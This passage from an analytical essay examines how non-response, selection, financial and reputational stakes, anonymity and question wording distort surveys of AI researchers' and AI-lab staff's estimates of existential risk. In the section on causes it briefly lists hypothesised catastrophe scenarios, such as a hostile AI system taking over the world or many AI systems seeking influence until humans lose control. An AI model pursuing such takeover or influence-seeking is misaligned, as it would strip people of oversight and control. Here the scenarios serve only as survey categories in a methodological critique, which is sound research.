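The people who didn't reply might have disagreed with those who did. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had long criticised AI research and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. To see whether other non-respondents shared his view, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to take part. Three agreed. Müller and Bostrom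 compared these three people's forecasts of when the machines would arrive with those of the other respondents and found no sign that non-respondents expected them later.

Three replies can show almost nothing about the other non-respondents. Even if half of all non-respondents were sceptics like Dreyfus, three people drawn at random would include no sceptics one time in eight. These three were also not a random draw, since 25 of the 28 still refused. The comparison covered only dates, so it can't show whether the people who stayed silent were less worried.

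AI Impacts has tried harder to prevent the problem. It emails each researcher individually, describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", pays respondents $50 and sends several reminders. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 it wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and that 2,778 people answered at least one question. Paying more doesn't seem to help. When Grace tried offering $100, fewer people replied, if anything.

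About 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the least worried 5% dropped out and another 5% skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. Because so few answers are missing, they can't change the median much.

The 85% who answered no questions are a harder problem. AI Impacts looked at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning they had at most discussed the subject a few times. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. These results are good evidence that the 5% median did not come from AI safety enthusiasts being more likely to take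 part. They are weaker evidence about sceptics who stayed away, because people who had thought little about the subject but still took the survey may differ from those who didn't take it.

Response rates differed between groups, though not always in the direction critics suspect. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers with a first degree from Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, and their median estimates of extinction risk were higher. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimate.

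In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Twelve people out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions, such as not wanting to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited in 2023 and declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many were written from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. He wanted a careful analysis of each risk instead of guesses. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers saw existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She responded to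 the suggestion that AI Impacts was biased by saying that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues disagreed among themselves more than people thought.

In reply, Grace defends asking the question but doesn't address how Dietterich's refusal affected the result. The survey lost a sceptic because of his scepticism. The vague invitation could not prevent that, because he decided after seeing the questions. But there can't have been many like him. AI Impacts says that about 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any, which in 2023 would be roughly 490 people. Even if all of them had answered 0%, the median would only be close to falling below 5%.

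Tim van Erven, another critic and a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, so his answers are in the data. Mitchell, also a critic, ignored her invitation because she generally ignores requests for work from strangers. She suspected that busy senior people do the same and leave the survey to their juniors, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes.

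### The UK survey

A survey by a team at University College London seems to contradict AI Impacts' findings. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Only about 3% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

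The two results are compatible, because a person's main worry is not a measure of how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks a flood of misinformation is nearly certain could reasonably name misinformation as their main worry. In AI Impacts' own survey, 86% of respondents said AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will follow human values and stay under human control, and some of them probably feared a catastrophe. Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in the summary *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

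Selection is at least as big a problem in this survey. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. The researchers assume there was some self-selection and write that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent all AI researchers perfectly.

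Even a figure as low as 3% can depend on who replies. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Half the sample thought AGI inevitable and a quarter disagreed. If more of the doubters had replied, the survey would have found even less concern about extinction.

### If studying the subject produced the belief

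People who work on AI risk can argue that selection by belief is harmless in their case, because studying the subject closely tends to make people worried. Doctors chose to go to medical school, but people don't usually discount their views on smoking for that reason. Similarly, if the staff of a safety organisation became worried by studying AI risk and took their jobs because of that worry, they are the people who have studied the subject.

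How people came to a belief matters, but a survey of staff at AI safety organisations leaves out those who studied the arguments and then went to work on something else. Suppose that 1,000 people study the arguments carefully. Two hundred conclude that the risk is 50% and 800 conclude that it is 5%, so their mean is 14% and their median is 5%. Half of the first group then take jobs at safety organisations, as do one in twenty of the second. Those organisations now employ 100 people who say 50% and 40 who say 5%. If all of them reply to a survey, the mean is 37% and the median is 50%. Even though every employee reached their view by honest study, the survey results greatly overstate the estimates of the whole group that studied the arguments. A survey of doctors about smoking would not have this problem, because almost all doctors reach the same conclusion and one who doubted it would still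 be a doctor.

The competing explanation is that people who already found dangerous AI plausible went looking for arguments about it. The Harvard event offers a little evidence, since 89 people answered the same question before and after it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, initial estimates did not differ noticeably between people who had read a great deal about the subject and those who had read a little. That suggests the event attracted worried people regardless of how much they had studied. Their mean estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, so most of the gap between them and AI researchers existed before the talk.

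The arguments had the largest effect on newcomers. Nine of the 15 people with little previous exposure raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. However, an hour with one speaker is very different from years of study. The speaker, MIRI's president Nate Soares, argued for a high risk and co-wrote the paper, and his arguments may be wrong even though they changed some people's estimates.

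AI Impacts found that researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who had not. Thinking about the subject may make people worried, or worried people may think about it more, and either would produce this result. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* aimed to measure how familiar its respondents were with theoretical safety research, but a link between familiarity and worry would be ambiguous for the same reason.

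To separate the explanations, researchers would have to record people's estimates before they study the subject and follow all of them, including those who lose interest. Courses on AI safety could ask applicants for an estimate at admission, at the end of the course and a few years later. Employers could ask when people apply, every year after that, and when they leave. If study is responsible, newcomers should start out close to similar people who never applied and become more worried as they learn. If selection is responsible, newcomers should arrive worried and change little afterwards.

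Even then, the people who apply might be the ones most likely to be persuaded by the arguments. A stronger test would be to pick people at random and pay them to spend several weeks on the best arguments from both sides. The 2022 tournament came closest, because it paid superforecasters to debate the question with experts, whether or not the superforecasters were already interested in the subject. Their median estimate of 0.38% is hard to reconcile with the idea that study alone leads most people to a high estimate.

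## What a stake in the answer does

A stake in the answer, meaning anything people stand to gain or lose from it, can change what they believe or what they report. This is separate from selection, which determines whose answers end up in a survey. An organisation that hired at random would have no selection effect, but after a few years its staff might still give different answers from those they would have given in another job.

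Money is one stake. Salaries and shares depend on the employer's success, and The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to offer shares to the public within a year. Many safety organisations depend on grants from people who think the risk deserves attention. Reputation is another stake, since someone who has said 50% in public for years will find it awkward to say 5%. Loyalty is a third, because colleagues at a safety organisation can take a very low estimate to mean that their work is pointless, and colleagues at an AI developer can take a high one as an accusation.

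### Which way the stakes pull

People at safety organisations have a reason to overestimate the risk, because a large risk makes their work important. One commenter on *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* acknowledged that they might have this bias. But an estimate doesn't have to be very high to interest funders. The Future Fund already took the risk seriously at 15%, so an organisation that wanted its money had a reason to avoid 1%, but much less reason to prefer 70% to 20%. A figure close to 100% might make a grant look like a waste.

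The same people also have reasons to understate the risk. Bensinger argued that people sound like sober scientists when they call a risk unlikely but worth worrying about, and like crackpots when they call it likely. Pessimists may also keep quiet for fear of causing a panic or speeding up a race between developers. Another commenter noticed that they gave unusually low probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI when talking to people whom a high number might put off. If this were common, anonymous surveys should produce higher figures than public statements, but the evidence for that is mixed.

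At an AI developer, a low figure protects the value of employees' shares and makes it easier for them to work there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he did not believe that his work reduced the risks, according to SMARTmania. Others can stay with a clear conscience by believing that the risks are small. Yet some developers' staff, including Evan Hubinger and Marcus Williams, have given high figures in public. TechSpot reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, said senior employees were more worried. Senior employees presumably own more shares, so if money determined their views, they should be less worried. However, Coxon's account is only one man's impression of his colleagues.

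Developers might also gain from a high figure. Ghaffary writes in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that critics have often dismissed technology executives' warnings as marketing for powerful products, or as a bid for regulation that favours large companies. Coxon denied that the fear was a stunt, and wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and sound more afraid in private. The marketing theory is more plausible for a chief executive's interview than for an engineer's anonymous answer, which has no marketing value. The theory also needs limits, because anyone who attributes low figures to greed and high figures to marketing can explain every possible answer and learns nothing from any of them.

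### Experiments on motivated judgement

Researchers can separate the effect of a stake from the effect of selection by assigning the stake at random. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident, randomly made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked both to predict what a judge would award. Accurate predictions earned a bonus. Plaintiffs predicted about $18,500 more than defendants when people learned their roles before reading the file, and about $7,000 more when they learned them afterwards.

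The bonus suggests that many of these people believed their predictions, since an insincere one would have cost them money. The timing suggests that the stake influenced them mainly by changing how they read the evidence. If the same is true of AI risk, someone who studied the arguments before joining an organisation is better protected against its influence than someone who first met them at work.

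Professional training doesn't remove the effect. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution's experts tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations, and the gap was larger on the scoring system that left more to judgement.

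Estimating a probability of extinction depends almost entirely on judgement, which is a reason to expect a large effect. But survey respondents, unlike the experts, usually have no client in a dispute, which is a reason to expect a smaller one. Nobody has run such an experiment on estimates of AI risk, so applying the result to them is guesswork, but it gives a sense of scale. With a spread like that of the Summit's answers, an effect of 0.85 standard deviations would put two opposed groups about 20 percentage points apart, even if they had started with identical beliefs.

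The gaps between organisations can be much larger than that. On Bensinger's second question, the mean answer was 21% among OpenAI staff and 80% among MIRI staff. This is the direction we would expect from their stakes. However, the mean among people who named another employer was 28%, much closer to OpenAI's, even though some of them also worked at organisations whose work would matter less if the risk were tiny. MIRI's higher mean is therefore probably not explained by a stake that all safety organisations share.

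Larger surveys show little difference between industry and universities. AI Impacts reports that median estimates of extinction risk were at least 5% in both groups in 2023. According to Karanam, about the same share of researchers in each group named existential risk as their main worry in the University College London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. But companies have an obvious interest in whether they should need creators' explicit permission to train on text and images, and 43% of industry researchers said they should, against 47% of academics.

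These results are evidence against a large effect of working in industry in general. They are much weaker evidence about the few companies that build the most advanced systems, because "industry" includes every company from OpenAI to a firm that uses AI to sort parcels. Selection could also hide an effect. If worried researchers were more likely to join companies and their jobs then made them less worried, the two groups could give the same answers.

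### Anonymous answers

Anonymity can stop people from shading their answers for an audience. It can't help with a belief that the stake has already changed.

It is unclear whether people give lower estimates in public than in private. One commenter compared Bensinger's results with about 15 earlier estimates, many of them public statements by people at the same organisations, and found that his ranked roughly fourth highest. That fits the idea that people give higher estimates anonymously. But the commenter also pointed to three earlier anonymous surveys, all with notably lower results than Bensinger's. The respondents and questions also differed, so neither comparison isolates the effect of anonymity.

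In Bensinger's survey, the 17 respondents who did not name an employer had a mean of about 45% on the second question, compared with 28% for those who named one other than MIRI. People with high estimates may have been more careful to hide their employer, or some of the 17 may have worked at MIRI. If five or six of them did, and answered like their colleagues, that would account for the whole difference. This is quite possible, since twelve of the survey's recipients at MIRI had not identified themselves.

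A proper test would randomly assign half of a group to answer under their names, then compare the two halves' answers. With only 20 people, the answers would vary too much for the test to detect any plausible effect.

A survey of twenty colleagues can't be very anonymous. They have heard each other argue about AI for years, and if a chart of the results has a single dot at 2%, most of them will know who put it there. Background questions make people even easier to identify. Three job types and two lengths of service divide 20 people into six groups averaging about three, and some groups will contain only one person.

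Even an average can reveal one person's answer. Suppose an organisation announces a mean of 60.0% from 20 people, then a mean of 58.0% after one more person returns from holiday and replies. As probabilities, the first 20 answers add up to 12.00 and all 21 add up to 12.18, so the last person's answer was about 18%. Anyone who knows who was on holiday can tell whose answer that was.

When the employer runs the survey, the people reading the raw answers may also decide on pay and promotion. Respondents who know this have a reason to stay close to what management thinks, even if management would never punish them for disagreeing. The employer also chooses the wording, which average to report, and whether to publish. If ten safety organisations poll their staff and only the three most alarmed publish, readers will get a misleading impression of the field even if each survey is accurate. Conjecture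 had all of these choices to make, but that doesn't show that it made any of them badly.

### What developers' staff have said

No anonymous 2025 or 2026 survey of AI developers' staff appears to have published probabilities of existential catastrophe, and other sources can't replace one. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania wrote about the series. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

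The website Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. The respondents had published on AI but did not necessarily work for AI developers, and an answer of "very plausible" does not give a probability.

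Private messages are closer to what a good anonymous survey would try to capture. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote "It's what we've all been saying" in a staff group chat, according to The Irish Times, which spoke to a dozen employees across several companies. A chat like this is good evidence that some staff speak more freely among themselves. It can't show how many agree, because staff who think Coxon is wrong may be in a different chat or may have kept quiet in this one.

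The largest collection of employees' names is on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July 2026. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It also says that capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI systems. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI.

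More than a thousand employees signed the letter, but unlike a survey, it doesn't record who would answer "no", and nobody knows how many employees saw it and chose not to sign. A signature is also very weak evidence of how high the signer thinks the risk is. Hubinger, Nanda and Williams all signed, although the figures they have given range from at least 10% to a reported 70%. Somebody whose estimate is 1% could sign too, since preparing tools takes few resources, while somebody at 90% might refuse because they want development to stop now.

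Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also endorsed the idea in a company statement, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Six of the 13 signatories of a 2024 letter criticising the companies' confidentiality agreements did the same, according to The Hill. If so many people stay anonymous when making a request that their employers support, some will probably hesitate to give an unwelcome risk estimate in an employer's survey.

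### Remedies

An outside surveyor can keep the raw answers away from managers and promise in advance to publish the results whatever they are, but may have interests too. In response to the charge that it wants to please its funders, AI Impacts says that money for this work has been easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to put the bias back. This is a reasonable answer about money, but a surveyor who sincerely shares the funders' views might still let them shape the questions, so it helps to have a sceptic check the wording.

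Organisations can also disclose respondents' interests, such as how many own shares in an AI developer. Readers then know to look for bias, but not how much to correct for it. Disclosure can also make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, and about $24 when the other person knew of their interest. In a small survey, listing each respondent's shareholdings beside their answer would also remove whatever anonymity they had, so it is safer to give a total for the whole group.

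Former employees no longer depend on the salary, and some agree with their worried ex-colleagues. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, said that Coxon was right, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. But comparing former employees with current staff is an imperfect test of the job's influence, because people who resign in alarm are more likely to make statements than people who leave for other reasons. Some former staff also still own shares, and others have signed agreements that limit what they can say. Asking the same people before and after they leave would be more informative. If their estimates changed after they left, and those of similar colleagues who stayed did not, the job had probably been influencing their answers, though whatever made them leave might also have changed their minds.

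Questions that resolve soon allow a more direct check. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose asking about early warning signs as well as the distant catastrophe. If staff give 20 alarming developments an average chance of 60% within two years, about 12 should happen. If only six do, the staff were too alarmed about the near future, and a reader has some reason to lower their figure for extinction. It is hard to say by how much, because people can misjudge the next two years and still be right about the next fifty. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the long-run relevance of questions that resolve quickly is often debatable.

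Reciprocal scoring is one suggested method for questions that won't resolve for decades. The organiser randomly divides skilled forecasters into teams and rewards each team for predicting the other's median. The teams learn their results within days, and nobody gains by exaggerating unless they expect the other team to exaggerate too. That exception is a serious weakness in a survey of one organisation's staff. If working for the same employer has raised everyone's estimate by 20 points, each team will be rewarded for correctly predicting the other's inflated median. The method therefore needs forecasters from outside the organisation, preferably with different stakes.

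## What the question asks about

Even forecasters with nothing at stake will give different figures if they are answering different questions. Questions about AI risk differ in the outcome they describe, which causes of that outcome are included, the deadline, and any condition respondents must assume, such as the existence of advanced AI. News reports often put two figures side by side without mentioning these differences.

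### One person's beliefs, four answers

Suppose Clara thinks there is a 60% chance that advanced AI will exist by 2100 and a 95% chance that it will exist eventually. If it does, she thinks there is a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe. She considers such a catastrophe equally likely to cause extinction or to leave people alive but permanently powerless. For simplicity, assume that only advanced AI can cause the catastrophe, and that it happens soon after the AI arrives or not at all.

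| Event in the question | Calculation | Clara's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 60% × 20% × 50% | 6% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 60% × 20% | 12% |
| Existential catastrophe at any time | 95% × 20% | 19% |
| Existential catastrophe, given advanced AI | 20% | 20% |

If everyone in two groups agreed with Clara, one survey could report 6% and the other 20%. A reader who saw only the figures would think the second group was about three times as worried.

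The wording of the questions explains part of the gap between Conjecture's staff and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, but the two groups also disagree. Conjecture's staff gave a median of 80% for an existential catastrophe through AI in any way, and the experts gave 3% for extinction by 2100. By the same rough arithmetic, someone who answered 80% to Conjecture's question, but shared Clara's views on timing and on what share of existential catastrophes would be extinctions, would give about 25% for extinction by 2100, which is still eight times the experts' figure. Conjecture's staff also expected AGI much sooner than Clara does, which would bring the answer closer to 40%.

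Conversions like this need a probability that advanced AI will exist by some date, and that probability depends heavily on what counts as advanced. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. In the next round, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One possible cause is that the people asked about all occupations had first estimated dates for four particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. In the 2023 forecasts, the chance of advanced AI by 2100 is well above 50% if "advanced" means able to do every task, but below 50% if it means able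 to do every occupation.

### Outcomes

In wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same experts about two disasters of very different sizes. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, with the same 2050 deadline, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

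Journalists sometimes use a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity as a stand-in for extinction. In an article that Insider.gr published in Greek as *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, Bloomberg's journalists asked whether AI will kill us all, answered "probably not", and then turned to the panel's question about such a disaster.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used a lower threshold for harm. It asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a costly enough cyberattack would qualify even if it killed nobody. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than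 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM also cites the 2022 tournament's figure of about 3% for extinction this century. We can't tell from these two figures which group is more worried, because they are for different outcomes, with deadlines 70 years apart.

The MIT study is harder to reconcile with the panel's question about the small disaster. The panel's experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031, which combined with their 62% implies roughly a 15% chance by that year. But if the 18 risks in the MIT study were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. The risks are not independent, since one cyberattack could count under several headings. The MIT study also counts damage to democracy or privacy, even without deaths or financial losses. That may explain much of the difference,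 though the two sets of experts probably disagree as well.

The informal term p(doom) doesn't refer to a fixed outcome. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small poll on an effective altruism forum, about 80% of 21 people did not count disempowerment as doom. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, likewise says he means "literally everyone on the planet dying", according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. By contrast, Conjecture, AI Impacts and the Summit on Existential Security all counted permanent disempowerment. Clara would halve her answer if she switched from these groups' definition to Soares's.

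*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* covers the broadest outcome, a future drastically less valuable than it could have been. If Clara expected people to live comfortably but never achieve most of what was possible, she could answer 50% on Bensinger's survey without being any more afraid of dying.

Some percentages in this debate are the share of people who agreed with a statement, not the probability of an outcome. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A researcher could have agreed whether they put the chance at 1% or 90%.

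### Causes

People who agree on the total risk can have very different disasters in mind. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett studied this in a survey of AI safety and governance researchers, which they ran in August 2020 and published in 2021. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to say how likely each of these scenarios was:

- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to take over the world.
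- Many AI systems learn to seek influence, and people die out or lose all control over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
- Developments in AI lead to or worsen a war that causes the catastrophe.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

There was also an option for other scenarios, which had the highest median, at 20%. The medians for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, but the 75 respondents' individual answers varied widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave three or more scenarios a chance of 10% or less. The six medians add up to less than 85%, even though the options together cover every possibility.

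People who agree on the total risk of an existential catastrophe from AI can still give different answers when a survey asks about one cause. Suppose two people both put the total risk at 20%. One thinks nine-tenths of it comes from AI that escapes human control, while the other thinks only three-tenths does and worries mainly about war. Both will answer 20% if a survey asks about AI catastrophe in general, but if it asks only about loss of control, the first will answer 18% and the second 6%.

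The median respondent to Carlier, Clarke and Schuett gave a total of 50% to the first three scenarios, in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals, so a question restricted to those scenarios would halve that person's answer. At Conjecture, the median for loss of control was only ten points below the median for all AI causes, so its staff apparently saw misuse as a much smaller part of the problem. A question written around one scenario can also become dated as views change. Since entering the field, 69% of Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's respondents had lowered their estimate for the single hostile system.

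A question about any AI cause is still ambiguous, because respondents have to decide what counts as caused by AI. If AI-driven military systems make a nuclear war more likely and political leaders then start one, some respondents will count it and others won't. The panel's experts disagreed about this too. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were large in their own right. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

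The Summit's 25% is hard to use as an estimate of AI risk because it covers extinction or disempowerment from any cause. If attendees attributed two-thirds of the total to AI, their figure for AI would be about 17%. They may well attribute more, since many of them work on AI safety and it is difficult to see how a pandemic or an asteroid could permanently disempower humanity without killing everyone.

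### Deadlines

The panel's experts gave forecasts for three dates. These are their medians for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 makes the figure ten times as large. The medians imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year after that.

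Readers therefore can't safely convert an estimate from one deadline to another by assuming the same risk every year. Evan Hubinger's estimate in the Los Angeles Times was a more than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. At a constant rate, 10% a decade would come to about 54% by 2100. But if Hubinger thinks the danger is greatest while AI is overtaking people, his estimate for 2100 might be only slightly above his estimate for the decade. A reader can safely conclude only that his estimate for 2100 isn't lower.

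*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* quotes Geoffrey Irving's estimate of 50% without a deadline, so that figure is equally hard to interpret. Irving could agree with Hubinger about the next decade and expect most of the danger later, or he could be far more worried than Hubinger about both periods.

### Conditions

The panel's two scenarios differ in how capable AI is by 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the rapid scenario as about five times as dangerous, which fits the medians for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve.

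These figures don't prove that slowing AI down would remove four-fifths of the risk. Progress might be slow because governments restricted it or because the technology reached its limits, and the experts may have imagined other differences between the two worlds. But they did give a causal reason in writing, which was that rapid progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

A report that quotes only the 10% leaves out how likely rapid progress is. An expert who agreed with the medians would put the overall risk by 2100 at 10% if they were sure of rapid progress, but at 4.4% if they thought rapid progress had a 30% chance and slow progress a 70% chance.

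The condition can also be about what people do to prevent a disaster. The MIT team had its experts repeat their estimates for a scenario called "Pragmatic Mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to address AI risks. The experts' estimates then put five of the 24 risks at more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, down from 18, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The 70% reported for Marcus Williams of OpenAI instead assumes that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

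Most surveys leave respondents to guess how much regulation or safety work to assume. The organisers of the Harvard event added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" to AI Impacts' question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Anyone who took this to rule out regulation had reason to give a higher answer than they would have to the original question.

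A low estimate can rest on an unstated assumption about policy. Suppose Dev thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will regulate AI strictly. He puts the risk at 1% if they do and 30% if they don't, so his overall estimate is 6.8%. If governments took that figure as a reason not to regulate, the risk would rise to 30% by his own estimate. A commenter on an essay by the writer Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, raised the same objection to using forecasters' lack of alarm as an argument against regulation.

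### AI Impacts' four questions

In 2023, AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of its question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The first covered any such outcome from future AI advances. The second covered only outcomes caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems. The third added a 100-year limit to the first. Because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, any large difference between the answers should come from the wording.

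All respondents also got the separate question about high-level machine intelligence, in which they divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
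| The same as the general version, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The second result is odd because losing control of AI is one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the narrower question should get a lower answer, or at most the same one. Instead, its median was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. Naming a cause may make a catastrophe easier to imagine. But the doubled median exaggerates the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once just over half of them say 10% or more. That share was 47% for the broader question and 51% for the narrower one, and chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten.

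The median answer was 5% both with and without the 100-year limit, but the limit reduced the share of people who said 10% or more by six percentage points.

Round numbers also help explain why the median for the general version doubled between the third and fourth rounds. Across all three versions, about 47% of respondents said 10% or more in 2023. In the fourth round, 51% of 1,489 respondents did, according to Portfolio, and 26% said 25% or more. The mean across the three versions was 18.2%. Hanania gives the quartiles for that round as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less.

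The mean answer to the question about extremely bad outcomes was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general version. If anything, it should have been higher, because the outcome was at least as broad and respondents had to assume that very powerful AI would arrive. The form of the question appears to have mattered more here than this assumption, perhaps because dividing 100% among five outcomes made people give less to the worst one.

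In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts combines the versions of the question without assuming that they are equivalent. Someone who gives a catastrophe within 100 years at least a 5% chance should give one at any time at least the same chance. The risk from all AI causes combined also can't be lower than the risk from loss of control. Since every median was at least 5%, AI Impacts concludes that the typical researcher puts the total risk at 5% or more. This reasoning sets a lower limit for the broad event, but no limit for a narrower one, such as literal extinction.

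Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges that nobody knows how much of their probability respondents meant for literal extinction. She suspects it may be a small part, because some commented on other outcomes and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. Gizmodo nevertheless reported a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That wording narrows the outcome to extinction and adds loss of control as the cause. The version of the question that named this cause had a median answer of 10%. AI Impacts could find out how much of the 5% is extinction by asking respondents to split their answer between extinction and disempowerment.

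## Anchoring and the format of the answer

People who understand a question the same way and believe the same thing can still give different numbers. Few of them have a ready-made probability of extinction, so they work one out when they take the survey, and a number they have just seen can pull their answer towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring. People also tend to give different numbers when they fill in a box followed by a percent sign than when they fill in a blank after "1 in".

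### How strong anchoring is

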